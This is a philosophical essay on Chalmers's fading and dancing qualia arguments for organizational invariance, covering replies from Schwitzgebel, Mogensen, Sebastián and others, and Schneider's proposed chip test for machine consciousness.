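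In the series of systems from Chalmers to Robot, Schwitzgebel calls Chalmers Entity 0 and Robot Entity N. We should presumably trust Entity 0 when it describes its experience. We are supposed to have doubts about Entity N, and it would be very odd to have those doubts but feel sure about Entity N − 1, which has a single neuron left. For the systems in between, we could start with Chalmers and extend our trust along the series, or start with Robot and extend our distrust in the other direction. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer one to the other.

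Chalmers couldn't avoid this just by showing that introspection is infallible, because a sceptic could say that Robot doesn't introspect but goes through some other process that ends in the same words. We would then have to find out whether the systems in the middle introspect or only go through that other process.

Chalmers has an answer to the sceptic. He never proposes to find out what the intermediate systems experience by asking them, because he knows in advance what they will say. His principle is about conscious beings, and by the sceptic's own account, Robot isn't one. A half-silicon person who says something false about their experience is mistaken about their own mind, whereas Robot can say the same thing without anyone making that mistake. So it isn't arbitrary to expect more from the person.

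But why should being conscious make someone a good judge of their experience, when it has no effect on how the brain arrives at the judgment? Chalmers answers that conscious beings have been good judges in all the cases we know. Schwitzgebel also quotes Block's observation that familiar cases give us no precedent for such massive unreliability. Both points rely on the evidence from ordinary people, who have no silicon brain parts.

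The same difficulty can arise for the switch, although Chalmers's presentation makes it easy to miss. He supposes for convenience that he is one of the two neighbouring systems that differ in experience, but the argument guarantees only that such a pair exists somewhere in the series. One system might be 60 per cent silicon and the other 70 per cent. In that case the subject has a mostly silicon brain before anyone flips the switch, and a sceptic will wonder whether to trust such a subject about anything.

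Chalmers can avoid this if, as he suggests, colour experience depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, because the subject can then be an ordinary person with a single silicon patch. That person is about as close to the familiar cases as the experiment allows. However, Schwitzgebel's module also fits this person best, because they judge their experiences with normal neurons that can't detect that the signals now come from silicon.

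### Might our own experience be dancing now?

Chalmers also accepts the noticing principle because we seem to rely on it ourselves. The molecules in your brain are constantly moving, and the atoms in it change. Evolution has presumably made the brain's functional properties fairly robust, because an animal needs them to survive. But there would have been no selection pressure to keep its other properties constant. If experience depends on those other properties, Chalmers says, our qualia may be dancing before our eyes all the time.

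Most of us don't take seriously the possibility that our own colour experiences are switching. Chalmers thinks this is because we assume we would notice. Anyone who says that the subject of the experiment can't notice has given up that assumption, so they can't use it to reassure themselves that their own colour experiences are stable.

The argument is strongest against somebody who thinks that experience depends on physical details but has no idea which. Somebody who thinks it depends on what *kinds* of molecule a neuron contains can reply that experience stays the same when one potassium ion replaces another, because the cell still contains the same kinds of molecule and ion. Replacing the neuron with a chip changes those kinds. Chalmers claims that there is no principled reason to treat a change to silicon differently from a change within neurons, and that the only principled place to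 draw a line is at the functional level. That seems too quick, because there is a principled distinction between swapping one molecule of water for another and swapping water for alcohol.

Still, opponents have to choose their details carefully. If they say that experience depends on the exact concentration of some chemical, which might rise and fall during the day without affecting what the neurons do, Chalmers's worry fully applies again.

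Vacchablogga raises a sceptical problem that remains even if nothing in the brain changes. Suppose the general principle is false, so that a rational being can be wrong about its experiences because of what it consists of. How do you know that you aren't such a being? You might reply that you are human, and that the restricted principle guarantees that humans are good judges. But you would need some reason to believe the restricted principle, and Vacchablogga can't find a good one:

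- The evidence that humans judge their experiences accurately is mostly circular.
- Simplicity helps against the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving you, because a world with a demon is more complicated than one without. But it isn't especially complicated to suppose that our material makes us bad judges.
- Evolution can't have selected good judges over bad ones that functioned identically, because they would have survived and reproduced equally well.
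- Perhaps most materials are suitable. If 99 per cent of them support consciousness, there might be only a 1 per cent chance that ours doesn't. But nobody knows how to find out the percentage if functionalism is false.

(If the percentage really were that high, silicon would probably support consciousness too, and functionalism would be almost right in practice.)

It would be disturbing to learn that we can't know our own experiences, but that isn't evidence that we can. Likewise, the fact that a sailor would be lost if his only compass were wrong doesn't give him a reason to think it is right.

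A defender could instead argue that we *know* our colours aren't dancing, and that we wouldn't know this if the noticing principle were false, so the principle is true. Many philosophers like arguments of this form, because it is easier to believe that we know ordinary things than to believe a theory that implies we don't. But the opponent can reject the second premise. We consist of the usual material, so the restricted principle, if true, accounts for our knowledge just as well as the general one does. The argument may therefore give us a reason to believe one of the principles, but not to choose the one that Chalmers needs.

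Vacchablogga concludes that scepticism gives us only a practical reason to accept the general principle, and only for some purposes. Researchers developing a theory of consciousness have to rely on what they know about their own experiences. If they know nothing about them, the project is hopeless whatever they assume, so they may as well assume that they know something. Vacchablogga compares them to drug developers whose work can succeed only if an untested assumption about the drug's pharmacology is true. The developers have good reason to proceed on that assumption, but if it also implies that the drug is safe, their reason for proceeding shouldn't make you more confident about taking it. Similarly, Vacchablogga thinks the practical reason shouldn't reassure anybody considering whether to upload their mind to a computer.

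The practical reason may also be weaker for the switch than for gradual replacement. In gradual replacement, Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now. If van Heuveln and colleagues are right about memory, the subject of the switching experiment is wrong only about how the apple looked before. If our own colour experiences switched in this way, we could still describe our present experience and say whether two patches side by side looked alike. We couldn't reliably compare things seen at different times, which would ruin many psychology experiments, but we wouldn't have the complete ignorance that would make a theory of consciousness impossible.

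### What the main theories do with the principle

Some functionalists hold that an experience *is* a functional state. On this view, the switch can't change the subject's experience, because it doesn't change their functional state. These functionalists can accept Chalmers's conclusion without assuming anything about noticing. They could even admit that people sometimes fail to notice large changes in experience, as long as those changes are also changes in functioning. But if they defend the noticing principle by appealing to their theory, they can't use the switch to prove that theory to anyone else. Chalmers says it would be circular to defend analytic functionalism, the view that mental terms have functional meanings, in this way.

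Chalmers calls his view nonreductive functionalism. He thinks that functional organization determines experience under the laws of nature, but that experience need not be the same thing as functional organization. He gives two reasons why his arguments can't show more than this. First, unnoticed dancing qualia seem coherent, even if they are implausible. Second, the arguments start from the fact that some brains are conscious, which we know from experience rather than logic. So even if dancing qualia were contradictory, we could infer only that *if* one system with a certain organization has an experience, every system with that organization has it.

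Chalmers needs the noticing principle more than other functionalists do, because he accepts that experience and functioning may be distinct and so must give some reason to think that the laws of nature keep them together. If organizational invariance is true, it helps explain why we notice changes in our experience, since every such change comes with a change in how the brain works. But an opponent will say that the restricted principle explains our success in noticing just as well.

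Biological theories allow the general principle to be false. Mogensen describes one on which consciousness is essentially a kind of functional organization *of neural tissue*, just as water is essentially the liquid form of H₂O and not of any other clear, drinkable substance. Someone with this view will expect introspection to work in normal brains but won't be surprised if it fails in a brain with silicon parts. The theory gives an independent reason to think neurons matter, so it no longer looks arbitrary to claim only that introspection works in creatures like us.

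A biological theory needn't imply that switching to silicon turns an experience of red into one of blue, though. On the version that Mogensen develops, each experience is a pattern of activity across much of the brain, and a different experience requires a different pattern. When the surgeon flips the switch, the overall pattern stays the same. It may become less clear whether the pattern counts as *brain* activity, but it hasn't become the pattern for blue. Someone who holds this theory could agree with Chalmers that colour experiences never switch back and forth unnoticed, and still deny that a fully silicon system would be conscious.

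Illusionists think that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers usually conceive of it, doesn't exist and only seems to. They don't need the noticing principle, because on their view the subject has no qualia that could dance. Dennett leaned toward this view in his discussion of the coffee tasters. Vacchablogga notes that the practical argument for the principle doesn't work against illusionists either, since they don't need to rely on knowledge of their experiences to develop their theory. They might even welcome the sceptical worry, because if the existence of qualia implies that we could be completely wrong about them, that could be a reason to stop believing in qualia.

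### Panpsychism and Marta's headache

Panpsychists hold that mentality is fundamental and exists throughout the world. A weaker view, panprotopsychism, is that the basic physical entities needn't be conscious but have an inner nature that gives rise to consciousness when they combine in the right way. Physics describes how the basic entities behave and relate to one another, but not what they are like in themselves. Panpsychists think consciousness depends on this inner nature.

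Chalmers has shown sympathy for both panpsychism and organizational invariance, but Sebastián argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that he can't hold both. Sebastián assumes for simplicity that the basic entities are all of one kind, which he calls strings. Suppose somebody with a headache is looking at a red apple, and surgeons replace her neurons with other things that do the same job. If she then has no experience, or a different one, organizational invariance is false. If she has the same experience, that counts against panpsychism. The replacements might be transistors, vacuum tubes or even people, which contain different numbers of strings in very different arrangements. If none of this affects her experience, it is hard to see what the inner nature of the strings contributes to it.

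A panpsychist could say that the inner nature of strings determines only whether a system is conscious, while something else determines what its experiences are like. Sebastián replies that this gives up the main reason for being a panpsychist. Chalmers and others have argued that we can conceive of a world that is physically just like ours but has no consciousness, and that this is a serious problem for materialism. Panpsychists answer that the basic entities in such a world would have a different inner nature. But we can also conceive of a physically identical world where people have different experiences, such as seeing blue where we see red. If inner nature doesn't determine what experiences are like, panpsychists can't give the same answer.

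They could instead accept that the surgery changes the experience but say that the new one is "supersimilar" to the old, meaning that nobody could tell them apart by having them. Sebastián finds it unclear in what sense two experiences are different if they don't seem different and don't lead to different behaviour. He adds that change blindness doesn't support this reply, because people can see the changes they missed once they attend to the right thing.

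Sebastián's other argument is a new version of the switch. He imagines a world that physics would describe exactly as it describes ours, but that contains two kinds of basic entity, strings and strings⁻. Both behave in the same way, but only strings can give rise to consciousness. Marta has a brain made of strings and a terrible headache. Surgeons give her a duplicate of the circuit responsible for the pain, made of strings⁻, and a switch to choose between the two circuits. If panpsychism is true, the headache disappears when the duplicate is in use and returns when the original is. Marta can't notice any difference, even though she concentrates on the pain.

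Chalmers's two circuits are made of different materials, whereas Marta's are physical duplicates, so even the most detailed description in the language of physics would be the same for both. If we find it absurd that a person could fail to notice dancing qualia, we should find Marta's case absurd too. Sebastián thinks we should then reject the panpsychism that led to it.

A panpsychist might reply that Marta's world is merely possible, while Chalmers is talking about the actual world. Sebastián answers that panpsychists can't know that they don't live in Marta's world. Before her operation, Marta has the same evidence as a woman with an identical brain in a world that contains only ordinary strings. If that evidence justifies the other woman in believing that qualia never dance unnoticed, it should also justify Marta, who would be wrong. Sebastián concludes that panpsychism undercuts the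 evidence for the noticing principle, though it doesn't show that qualia do dance.

This conclusion depends on a strict view of evidence. Sebastián says that a fact isn't evidence for a hypothesis if it is compatible with a relevant possibility in which the hypothesis is false. A clock that shows ten is normally good evidence that it is ten, but perhaps not when you have a very important meeting at half past and need to rule out that the clock has stopped. He argues that once panpsychism is under discussion, every world that fits our physics is relevant. A panpsychist can accept that these worlds are relevant and still think that some are much less likely than others. A world with two kinds of basic entity that behave identically is more complicated than a world with one, so it seems reasonable to think that we probably live in the simpler world.

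That reply doesn't answer Sebastián's argument about replacing neurons. Even in a world with only one kind of string, a chip and a neuron would contain different numbers of strings in different arrangements. A panpsychist who wants to keep organizational invariance has to explain why inner nature matters so much to experience when these differences in number and arrangement don't matter at all.

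## Does it matter whether the replacement is gradual or sudden?

In the switching argument, the subject has to miss a sudden change in experience. In Chalmers's companion argument, about gradual replacement, experience need not change while the subject is attending to it. The problem is instead that Joe, whose brain is half silicon, is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. An opponent of organizational invariance has to answer both arguments, and a reply to one may not work against the other.

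### Joe at the basketball game

Chalmers wants to refute the claim that his silicon isomorph, Robot, has no experience, so he starts by assuming it. He pictures himself at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans, with a throbbing headache, seeing the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot says and does the same things there but experiences nothing. In the series of systems between them, chips replace more and more neurons, so the experience must disappear somewhere along the way.

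Experience could vanish all at once. One system would experience the whole game, and the next, with a single extra chip, would experience nothing. Chalmers calls this possibility "suddenly disappearing qualia" and finds it very implausible. Any point chosen for the disappearance, such as when 50 or 25 per cent of the neurons remain, would be arbitrary. If the surgeon replaced the crucial neuron bit by bit, replacing a few molecules might be enough to end experience. The laws of nature would also have to include a sudden jump, which no fundamental law we know does. Chalmers considers the reply that in some physical systems a tiny change in one quantity produces a large change in another. But the second quantity still passes through the values in between, so experience would still fade.

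Joe is the system halfway through the gradual replacement. If experience fades, there are many ways to imagine what his is like. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, suggests that Joe might have half a visual field, or a whole one that is hazy or low in colour. In Chalmers's version, Joe sees faint pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of the roar of the crowd, and feels a mild twinge instead of a headache. Joe also responds differently to many shades that look the same to him.

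Joe is still a functional isomorph of Chalmers, so he exclaims about the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judgments are functional states, he also judges that the uniforms look bright. Chalmers thinks a rational, conscious being couldn't be this badly wrong about his own experience. Since Chalmers has also rejected the idea that experience disappears suddenly, he concludes that Robot must be conscious.

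Chalmers denies that his argument from gradual replacement is a version of the sorites paradox, which it resembles. In that paradox, if taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Chalmers never assumes that one more chip can't make the difference between a faint experience and none. He allows that experience might fade smoothly to nothing, but objects to the kind of subject we would find partway through the replacement.

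The argument doesn't rule out inverted qualia, because a series of systems whose experiences run from red to blue needn't include anyone like Joe. The systems in between might have vivid experiences of intermediate colours, and their experiences might differ wherever they report a difference. They would be no more mistaken than the fully inverted isomorph at the end. Chalmers needs the switch to rule out inverted qualia.

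### Which mistake is harder to believe?

Joe is wrong about how the uniforms look to him now, while the switched subject may be wrong only about how the apple looked a moment ago. Even so, in 1995 Chalmers thought the switch was the stronger of the two arguments, including against absent qualia. He called dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" because the subject can't notice a change that is immediate and striking. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 1995), a shorter statement of his theory, uses only the switch argument.

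Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since come to regard the fading qualia argument as the stronger one, and cites a note in Chalmers's book *The Character of Consciousness* (2010). Mogensen doesn't give Chalmers's reason.

One possible reason, though it may not have been his, is that Joe's mistake can't be attributed to memory, which is how van Heuveln and colleagues explain the switched subject's mistake.

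Joe's case also conflicts with another principle Chalmers defends in *Facing Up*, structural coherence, which holds that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information available for report and the control of behaviour. For example, colours vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyses light along three corresponding axes. Joe breaks this match because he reports fine differences between shades that look alike to him. In the switched subject, the match holds at every moment, even when blue replaces red.

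On the other hand, if Schwitzgebel is right about disputes over how rich experience is, Joe's mistake has a familiar precedent, unlike failing to notice an apple change from red to blue. But those disputes are mostly about experience outside attention, and Joe is looking straight at the uniforms. Chalmers's later ranking therefore seems right, at least against opponents willing to say that memory deceives the switched subject.

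### Is Joe conscious at all?

Chalmers assumes that if Joe's experience hasn't vanished, it must have faded. Mogensen thinks there is another possibility, which he works out for his biological theory, where each experience is a pattern of activity across much of the brain:

1. Replacing neurons with chips leaves the pattern as it was and changes only the material. So no system in the series has the pattern for a faded experience.
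2. "Brain activity" is a vague term. No exact proportion of neurons separates a brain from something else, so in the middle of the series it is indeterminate whether the activity counts as brain activity.
3. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and determinate that he has no other. So it is indeterminate whether he is having any experience.
4. Nobody in the series has a faded experience, so nobody mistakes one for a vivid experience.

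Mogensen compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else.

Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, can explain how this avoids sudden disappearance. It holds that a vague term has many acceptable precise meanings, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose "brain" could acceptably mean a system with at least 30 per cent neurons, or at least 31, and so on up to 70, giving 41 precise meanings.

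| Neurons in the system | Meanings on which it is a brain | "It has the original experience" | "It has a faded experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41 of 41 | true | false |
| 60% | 31 of 41 | neither | false |
| 50% | 21 of 41 | neither | false |
| 40% | 11 of 41 | neither | false |
| 20% | 0 of 41 | false | false |

Only one of the 41 meanings makes it true that the system with 50 per cent neurons has the experience and the one with 49 per cent doesn't, so that statement isn't true. The same goes for every other pair of neighbours. If we let a claim's degree of truth depend on how many meanings make it true, the claim that the experience is present becomes gradually less true along the series.

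Joe will still insist that he is wide awake and enjoying the game. This doesn't worry Mogensen, because Robot says the same, and everyone who thinks Robot is unconscious already accepts that it can say so without being conscious. Chalmers's premise was only about conscious beings, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of indeterminate consciousness that would support extending it.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that there could be borderline cases of consciousness. They think a creature either has some experience, however faint, or has none. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to people by small steps, so it would be incredible if one step had separated conscious from unconscious life. He adds that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question. If consciousness is brain activity, and what counts as brain activity is vague, we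 should expect borderline cases.

The second point is fair, but Joe would be an odd borderline case. We usually imagine a creature on the edge of consciousness as having dim experiences, like those in the moments before sleep. But on Mogensen's account, there is no fact about whether Joe has a completely vivid experience of a basketball game or no experience at all.

### A sentence in ever fainter pencil

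Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. If they are right, one particular chip turns a brain into something else, and the vivid experience vanishes at that point. Supervaluationists must accept something similar, because the experience stops at some point on each of the 41 meanings. It is therefore true that there is such a point, although it isn't true of any particular point that the experience stops there. Mogensen therefore also argues that sudden disappearance is less absurd than Chalmers thinks.

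He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over down a page, pressing the pencil more lightly each time until it leaves no mark. The last readable sentence still describes socks as bright as those in the first. The pencil marks are the vehicle, and they fade, but the content stays the same until the marks can no longer convey it.

An experience also has content. Part of it might represent a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, though the experience itself is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. Mogensen suggests that as chips replace neurons, the experience itself, which is the vehicle for this content, gradually degrades but continues to represent the uniforms as bright. When the vehicle becomes too degraded to carry any content, the whole scene disappears at once. Until then, Joe is right about how the world appears to him. He misses only the change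 in the vehicle, which is unsurprising because people find it difficult to attend to anything about an experience except what it represents.

The comparison shows that a gradual change can end in a sudden loss without any mysterious law, but it is less clear that experience could work like this. Whether a faint row of marks still counts as a sentence depends partly on what readers can make out and on what we choose to call a sentence, whereas somebody's enjoyment of a basketball game presumably doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. Someone who identifies experience with brain activity, though, has to accept that the enjoyment depends on something with an equally blurred edge, and then the sudden loss needs no further explanation.

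### Replacing only the visual neurons

Suppose that instead of replacing neurons at random, the surgeon replaces all and only those that encode visual information. Someone who thinks that experience is brain activity might then expect Joe to hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. Joe would still praise the uniforms, so he would be the kind of subject Chalmers finds incredible, a rational, conscious man who is blind without realizing it.

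Mogensen has to deny that Joe would lose only his vision, so he appeals to what he calls neural holism. On this view, the activity that encodes a sound or a pain is conscious only as part of a pattern that spans the brain and combines all the information into one coherent whole. Replacing the visual neurons doesn't remove vision from that whole, because the chips still supply the visual information. Joe has all of the original experience if the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, and otherwise he has none of it.

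When people go blind after damage to the visual cortex, their overall pattern still belongs to a brain but no longer contains visual information, so they have an experience without vision.

Under neural holism, if replacing the visual neurons makes it indeterminate whether Joe's overall pattern is brain activity, it also makes it indeterminate whether his head hurts, even though the surgeon hasn't touched any neurons that encode pain. In his 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the need to assume neural holism the greatest weakness of his reply.

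Mogensen supports this with phenomenal holism, the more general view that the whole of a person's experience at a time is more basic than its parts. A pain or a patch of colour is conscious only because it belongs to such a whole. This would explain why a person's experiences at any one time always seem to belong together. Chalmers has accepted phenomenal holism, with some caveats, in work with the philosopher Tim Bayne. Unless he gives up the view, he will find it hard to object to Mogensen's use of it.

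Other philosophers reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for a visual experience, as in recurrent processing theory. But such activity need not be available to the processes that produce people's reports. If local theories are right, experience and introspection may not match even in healthy people, which undermines Chalmers's premise about conscious beings. So Chalmers's argument faces a problem if holism is true, and also if holism is false because a local theory is right. Mogensen admits that someone could reject holism without accepting a local theory, which may avoid both problems.

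### Falling off a cliff

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that qualia could disappear suddenly. They accept that a quantity governed by continuous equations can't jump, but point out that we are often less interested in how a system behaves at each instant than in its stable fixed points, the states near which it spends most of its time. A tiny change elsewhere can make one of these states disappear, which is an example of a bifurcation.

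Their example is an equation for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

Ḣ = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Ḣ is the rate at which the vividness is changing. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. The vividness stays where it is when Ḣ is zero, which always happens at H = 0, where there is no experience. It can also happen at a positive value of H. Dividing the right-hand side by H and setting the result to zero gives L + H² − H⁴ = 0, and the stable solution is

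H² = ½(1 + √(1 + 4L)).

If L is below −0.25, the number under the square root is negative and there is no such solution. Here is where a vivid experience settles as L falls:

| L | Vividness H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

Up to −0.25, losing neurons makes the experience only somewhat less vivid. With the slightest further loss, H can settle only at zero. Sebastián and Martínez say that the system "falls off a cliff" and the experience suddenly ends.

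The first of Mogensen's two main criticisms is that they give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one. They say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. He thinks his comparison with the pencilled sentence has the advantage of relying on familiar facts about contents and their vehicles.

He also points out that even at the cliff, H falls continuously from a positive value to zero, and that the equation doesn't determine whether the fall takes a millisecond or a week without further assumptions. Only the set of stable values changes abruptly. So the example doesn't contradict Chalmers's claim that when one magnitude depends on another in nature, it does so continuously. Sebastián and Martínez also can't say that a person is conscious only while H is at a stable value, because any vividness above zero means that there is some experience.

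The point about the slide matters less if we compare separate brains that have all had time to settle. None of them would settle at a vividness between 0.71 and zero, so the series would contain no Joe who stays barely conscious of the game. But the brain just before the drop would settle at 0.71, and its owner would still make a milder version of Joe's mistake by describing the experience exactly as someone at 1.00 does.

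Independent evidence of bifurcations in consciousness would help Sebastián and Martínez. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bifurcation in the brain activity that accompanies conscious access. But the reply needs a different kind, in which vividness collapses while the functioning stays exactly the same. If neurons interact in a way that produces an abrupt change, that interaction is part of the brain's functional organization, and a good set of chips would reproduce it.

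### Does vagueness help with the switch?

Mogensen's reply is about gradual replacement, and he does not argue that it applies to the switch. How well it applies there depends on how the switch affects the subject's experience.

Suppose the switch is meant to turn experience on and off, and the surgeon uses it to move a subject back and forth between 55 and 45 per cent neurons. Given the 41 meanings of "brain" from before, it is indeterminate in both positions whether the subject is conscious. There is no determinate change for the subject to miss, so the vagueness reply works here as it did for Joe. The reply also implies that experience does not alternate between vivid and tepid, as Chalmers pictures it, because no system in the series has a tepid experience.

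A swap from 75 to 25 per cent would take the subject from a vivid experience to none. But Chalmers avoids swapping as much as half of the brain, and there would be no conscious subject to notice the loss while it lasted. Mogensen remarks in a note that ordinary experience may consist of separate frames with gaps between them, and that we would expect these gaps to go unnoticed for the same reason. He contrasts this with the usual switching case, in which the subject is conscious throughout.

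The contrast matters when the switch is supposed to turn red into blue. An opponent might appeal to vagueness here too, and say that between 70 and 30 per cent neurons it is indeterminate whether the apple looks red or blue. Then no two systems that differ by only a tenth would determinately see different colours, so the surgeon couldn't point to any such pair and say that switching between them would change how the apple looks.

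This doesn't save the opponent from conflict with the noticing principle. On each precise meaning, there is some point in the series where a single chip turns red into blue. A subject who was switched back and forth at that point would be conscious, rational and attentive, and couldn't notice a large change in colour. Since this holds on every meaning, the supervaluationist has to accept that there could be such a subject, even though it is indeterminate where in the series they are. (If the colour passes gradually through purple instead, Chalmers's original argument about ten steps applies.)

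The on-and-off case has no such result. On each precise meaning, experience goes from vivid to absent at a particular point, and someone with no experience isn't misjudging one.

The surgeon may also avoid the vague middle of the series. If colour experience depends on a small area of the visual cortex, as Chalmers suggests, the surgeon can swap just that area in an otherwise ordinary person. An opponent who thinks the area's material fixes the colour must then say that the apple looks determinately red before the swap and determinately blue after it.

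Mogensen's own biological theory avoids the problem because it doesn't predict that silicon would produce a blue experience where neurons produced a red one. Someone who believes that silicon inverts colours can't give this reply, and still has to explain why a conscious person looking straight at the apple would fail to notice the change.

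## Could performing the experiment settle anything?

Chalmers says he could in principle have the switch installed in his own head and then tell the world what happened. But he thinks "there is no point performing the experiment", because we already know he would report that the apple stayed a constant red. He adds that he would be "even more convinced" afterwards that functional organization determines experience. He says this wouldn't be a proof, but the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously.

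These remarks don't fit together well. If we are certain what result an experiment will have, we should already have taken it into account, so seeing it shouldn't change what we believe.

### What an observer learns

Suppose you are watching the operation and think it equally likely that the apple's look will stay the same (S) or change (C). You know that the circuits are isomorphs, so you expect to hear "still red" either way. When you hear it, Bayes's rule gives

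P(S | "still red") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The experiment doesn't change your credence, and someone who started at 0.9 stays at 0.9. The noticing principle doesn't make the experiment more useful, because an observer who is sure of the principle will have ruled out C before the operation, and nothing the subject reports will persuade an observer who doubts it.

In a real operation, you would also be unsure whether the chips worked as intended, and the report would be evidence about that. Say you give a 50 per cent chance that they do, and a 20 per cent chance that someone with faulty chips would report nothing unusual. After an uneventful report, the probability that the chips work rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. This could matter a great deal to Searle, who doesn't believe that such chips are possible. But you would have learned about engineering, and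 S and C would still be equally likely.

### What the subject learns

The subject seems better placed than the observer to find out whether S or C is true, because the subject can see how the apple looks. If S is true, the apple looks red while the silicon circuit is in use, and if C is true, it looks blue. A subject who could use the apple's appearance as evidence would need only one flip.

Vacchablogga allows in a footnote that the subject's experiences might be evidence for the general noticing principle over the restricted one. But nobody else would have access to this evidence, and even the subject couldn't retain any knowledge of it, because the subject's final judgments would be the same whatever the experiences had been.

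| | If the look stays the same | If the look changes |
|---|---|---|
| Look of the apple with silicon in use | red | blue |
| Judgment at the time | "the same as before" | "the same as before" |
| Note written at the time | "still red" | "still red" |
| Belief the next day | "it never changed" | "it never changed" |

The subject has different evidence in the two columns but draws the same conclusion. To use the look of the apple as evidence, the subject has to judge whether it matches the earlier look, and the switch doesn't affect that judgment.

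Chalmers could still say that if S is true, the subject *knows* that the apple looks the same. Some philosophers similarly think that people who are awake can know it from what they see, even though a dreamer might be just as confident. On this view, Chalmers would have a reason for his conviction that the observer lacks. But he would have it only if he was right, so it wouldn't help him persuade an opponent. Once the experiment was over, he would also have to rely on a memory that he would have had whether or not he was right.

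A fake operation would strengthen Chalmers's conviction just as much. Suppose the surgeon installs nothing but keeps announcing that the switch has moved. Chalmers hears the same announcements and looks at the same apple. His brain goes through the same functional states as it would with a real switch, so he still judges that the apple's colour is constant.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016), in a reply to Schwitzgebel on his blog, proposes an experiment whose result we don't know in advance. In her scenario, it is 2045, and a company called I,Brain is gradually replacing parts of your ageing brain with microchips. You are awake while the surgeons replace a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness, and you check whether you have lost anything, such as part of your visual field. If you have, Schneider thinks you will probably notice, which would be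 a sign that the chip is "the wrong stuff".

A single failure might mean only that the chip was badly designed. But if engineers tried for years and never built one that worked, Schneider thinks we should perhaps conclude that the material can't give rise to consciousness. If the chips work, the material can support consciousness, at least in the right surroundings. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, she adds that neuroscientists would carefully check the patient for changes.

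Schneider wants to know whether an AI made of such chips could be conscious. Her test would have to use the same material and chip design as the AI. Even then, a pass wouldn't show that the AI was conscious, because it might have the wrong organization.

Unlike Chalmers, she thinks it is probably a mistake to assume brain chips will be functional isomorphs. They might process information faster than neurons, or be crude copies of a minicolumn (a small column of neurons in the cortex). So in her test the patient might report a loss.

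A reader of the blog pointed out that even a real loss wouldn't show that the material was incapable of consciousness. If surgeons replaced the visual part of your brain with the same part of a friend's brain, and you then couldn't see, you wouldn't conclude that neurons can't support consciousness. The transplanted tissue might even support some experience that wasn't yours. Schwitzgebel agreed, but didn't think this necessarily defeated Schneider's aims.

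### Exact chips and inexact chips

If the chip is an exact functional equivalent of the tissue it replaces, the patient will report no loss, for the same reason that the subject of the switching experiment says "still red". The test then can't detect an effect of the material even if there is one.

If the chip is not exact, the patient may say that the left side of the room has disappeared. This could be because silicon can't support visual experience, or because the chip isn't sending the signals that the old tissue would have sent. The signals must be at least part of the explanation, because the patient speaks using the rest of the brain, which would have carried on as usual if it had received the usual signals.

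A properly matched control experiment could not show that the silicon, rather than the chip's fault, caused a reported loss. The control would be a second patient, given a graft of living neurons with exactly the same fault as the chip. We could blame the silicon only if the patient with the chip reported a loss and the other patient did not. But the graft would be a functional isomorph of the faulty chip, so both patients would report the same loss.

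*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) divides biological theories of consciousness into Type A and Type B. According to Type A theories, a machine could in principle do all the brain's information processing, but only the biological version would be conscious. According to Type B theories, biology matters because it makes possible some kind of processing that machines can't do.

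Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a Type A theory could be true. But they argue, much as in the unfolding argument, that no experiment could support one, because a chip that did the same processing would leave people's reports unchanged.

Type B theories can be tested, and inexact chips might help. If engineers kept failing to make a chip that did what some piece of brain tissue does, we would have reason to think the tissue could do something silicon couldn't. But supporters of a Type B theory also have to show that this ability matters for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines the signals arriving along its branches. Experiments have linked it to consciousness, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't reproduce the features that matter. By contrast, the years of failure Schneider imagines might show that silicon can't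 do what the tissue does, but they wouldn't show whether the patients' experience depended on the material itself or on the processing they had lost.

Someone might reply that experience affects what neurons do, so a chip without experience could never send the right signals. If this were true, we would expect engineers to fail repeatedly to build a working chip. But we would also expect them to fail if neurons were too complicated for them to copy.

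### Whom would the chip test convince?

In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) argue that the chip test has an "audience problem". Anyone who would trust a fully silicon person's report doesn't need the test, and anyone who wouldn't trust it has no good reason to trust patients who are partly silicon. Schwitzgebel later used the same argument against Chalmers, but it is stronger against Schneider because her test relies on what the patients say.

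Schneider relies on the changes being small. After a single replacement, the patient still has an almost entirely biological brain, and any loss of experience should be small enough to assess before the surgeons continue. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that gradual change doesn't protect against error, and that people sometimes fall into error more easily when it happens gradually. They also see no reason to assume that a loss would occur early, while most of the brain was still biological.

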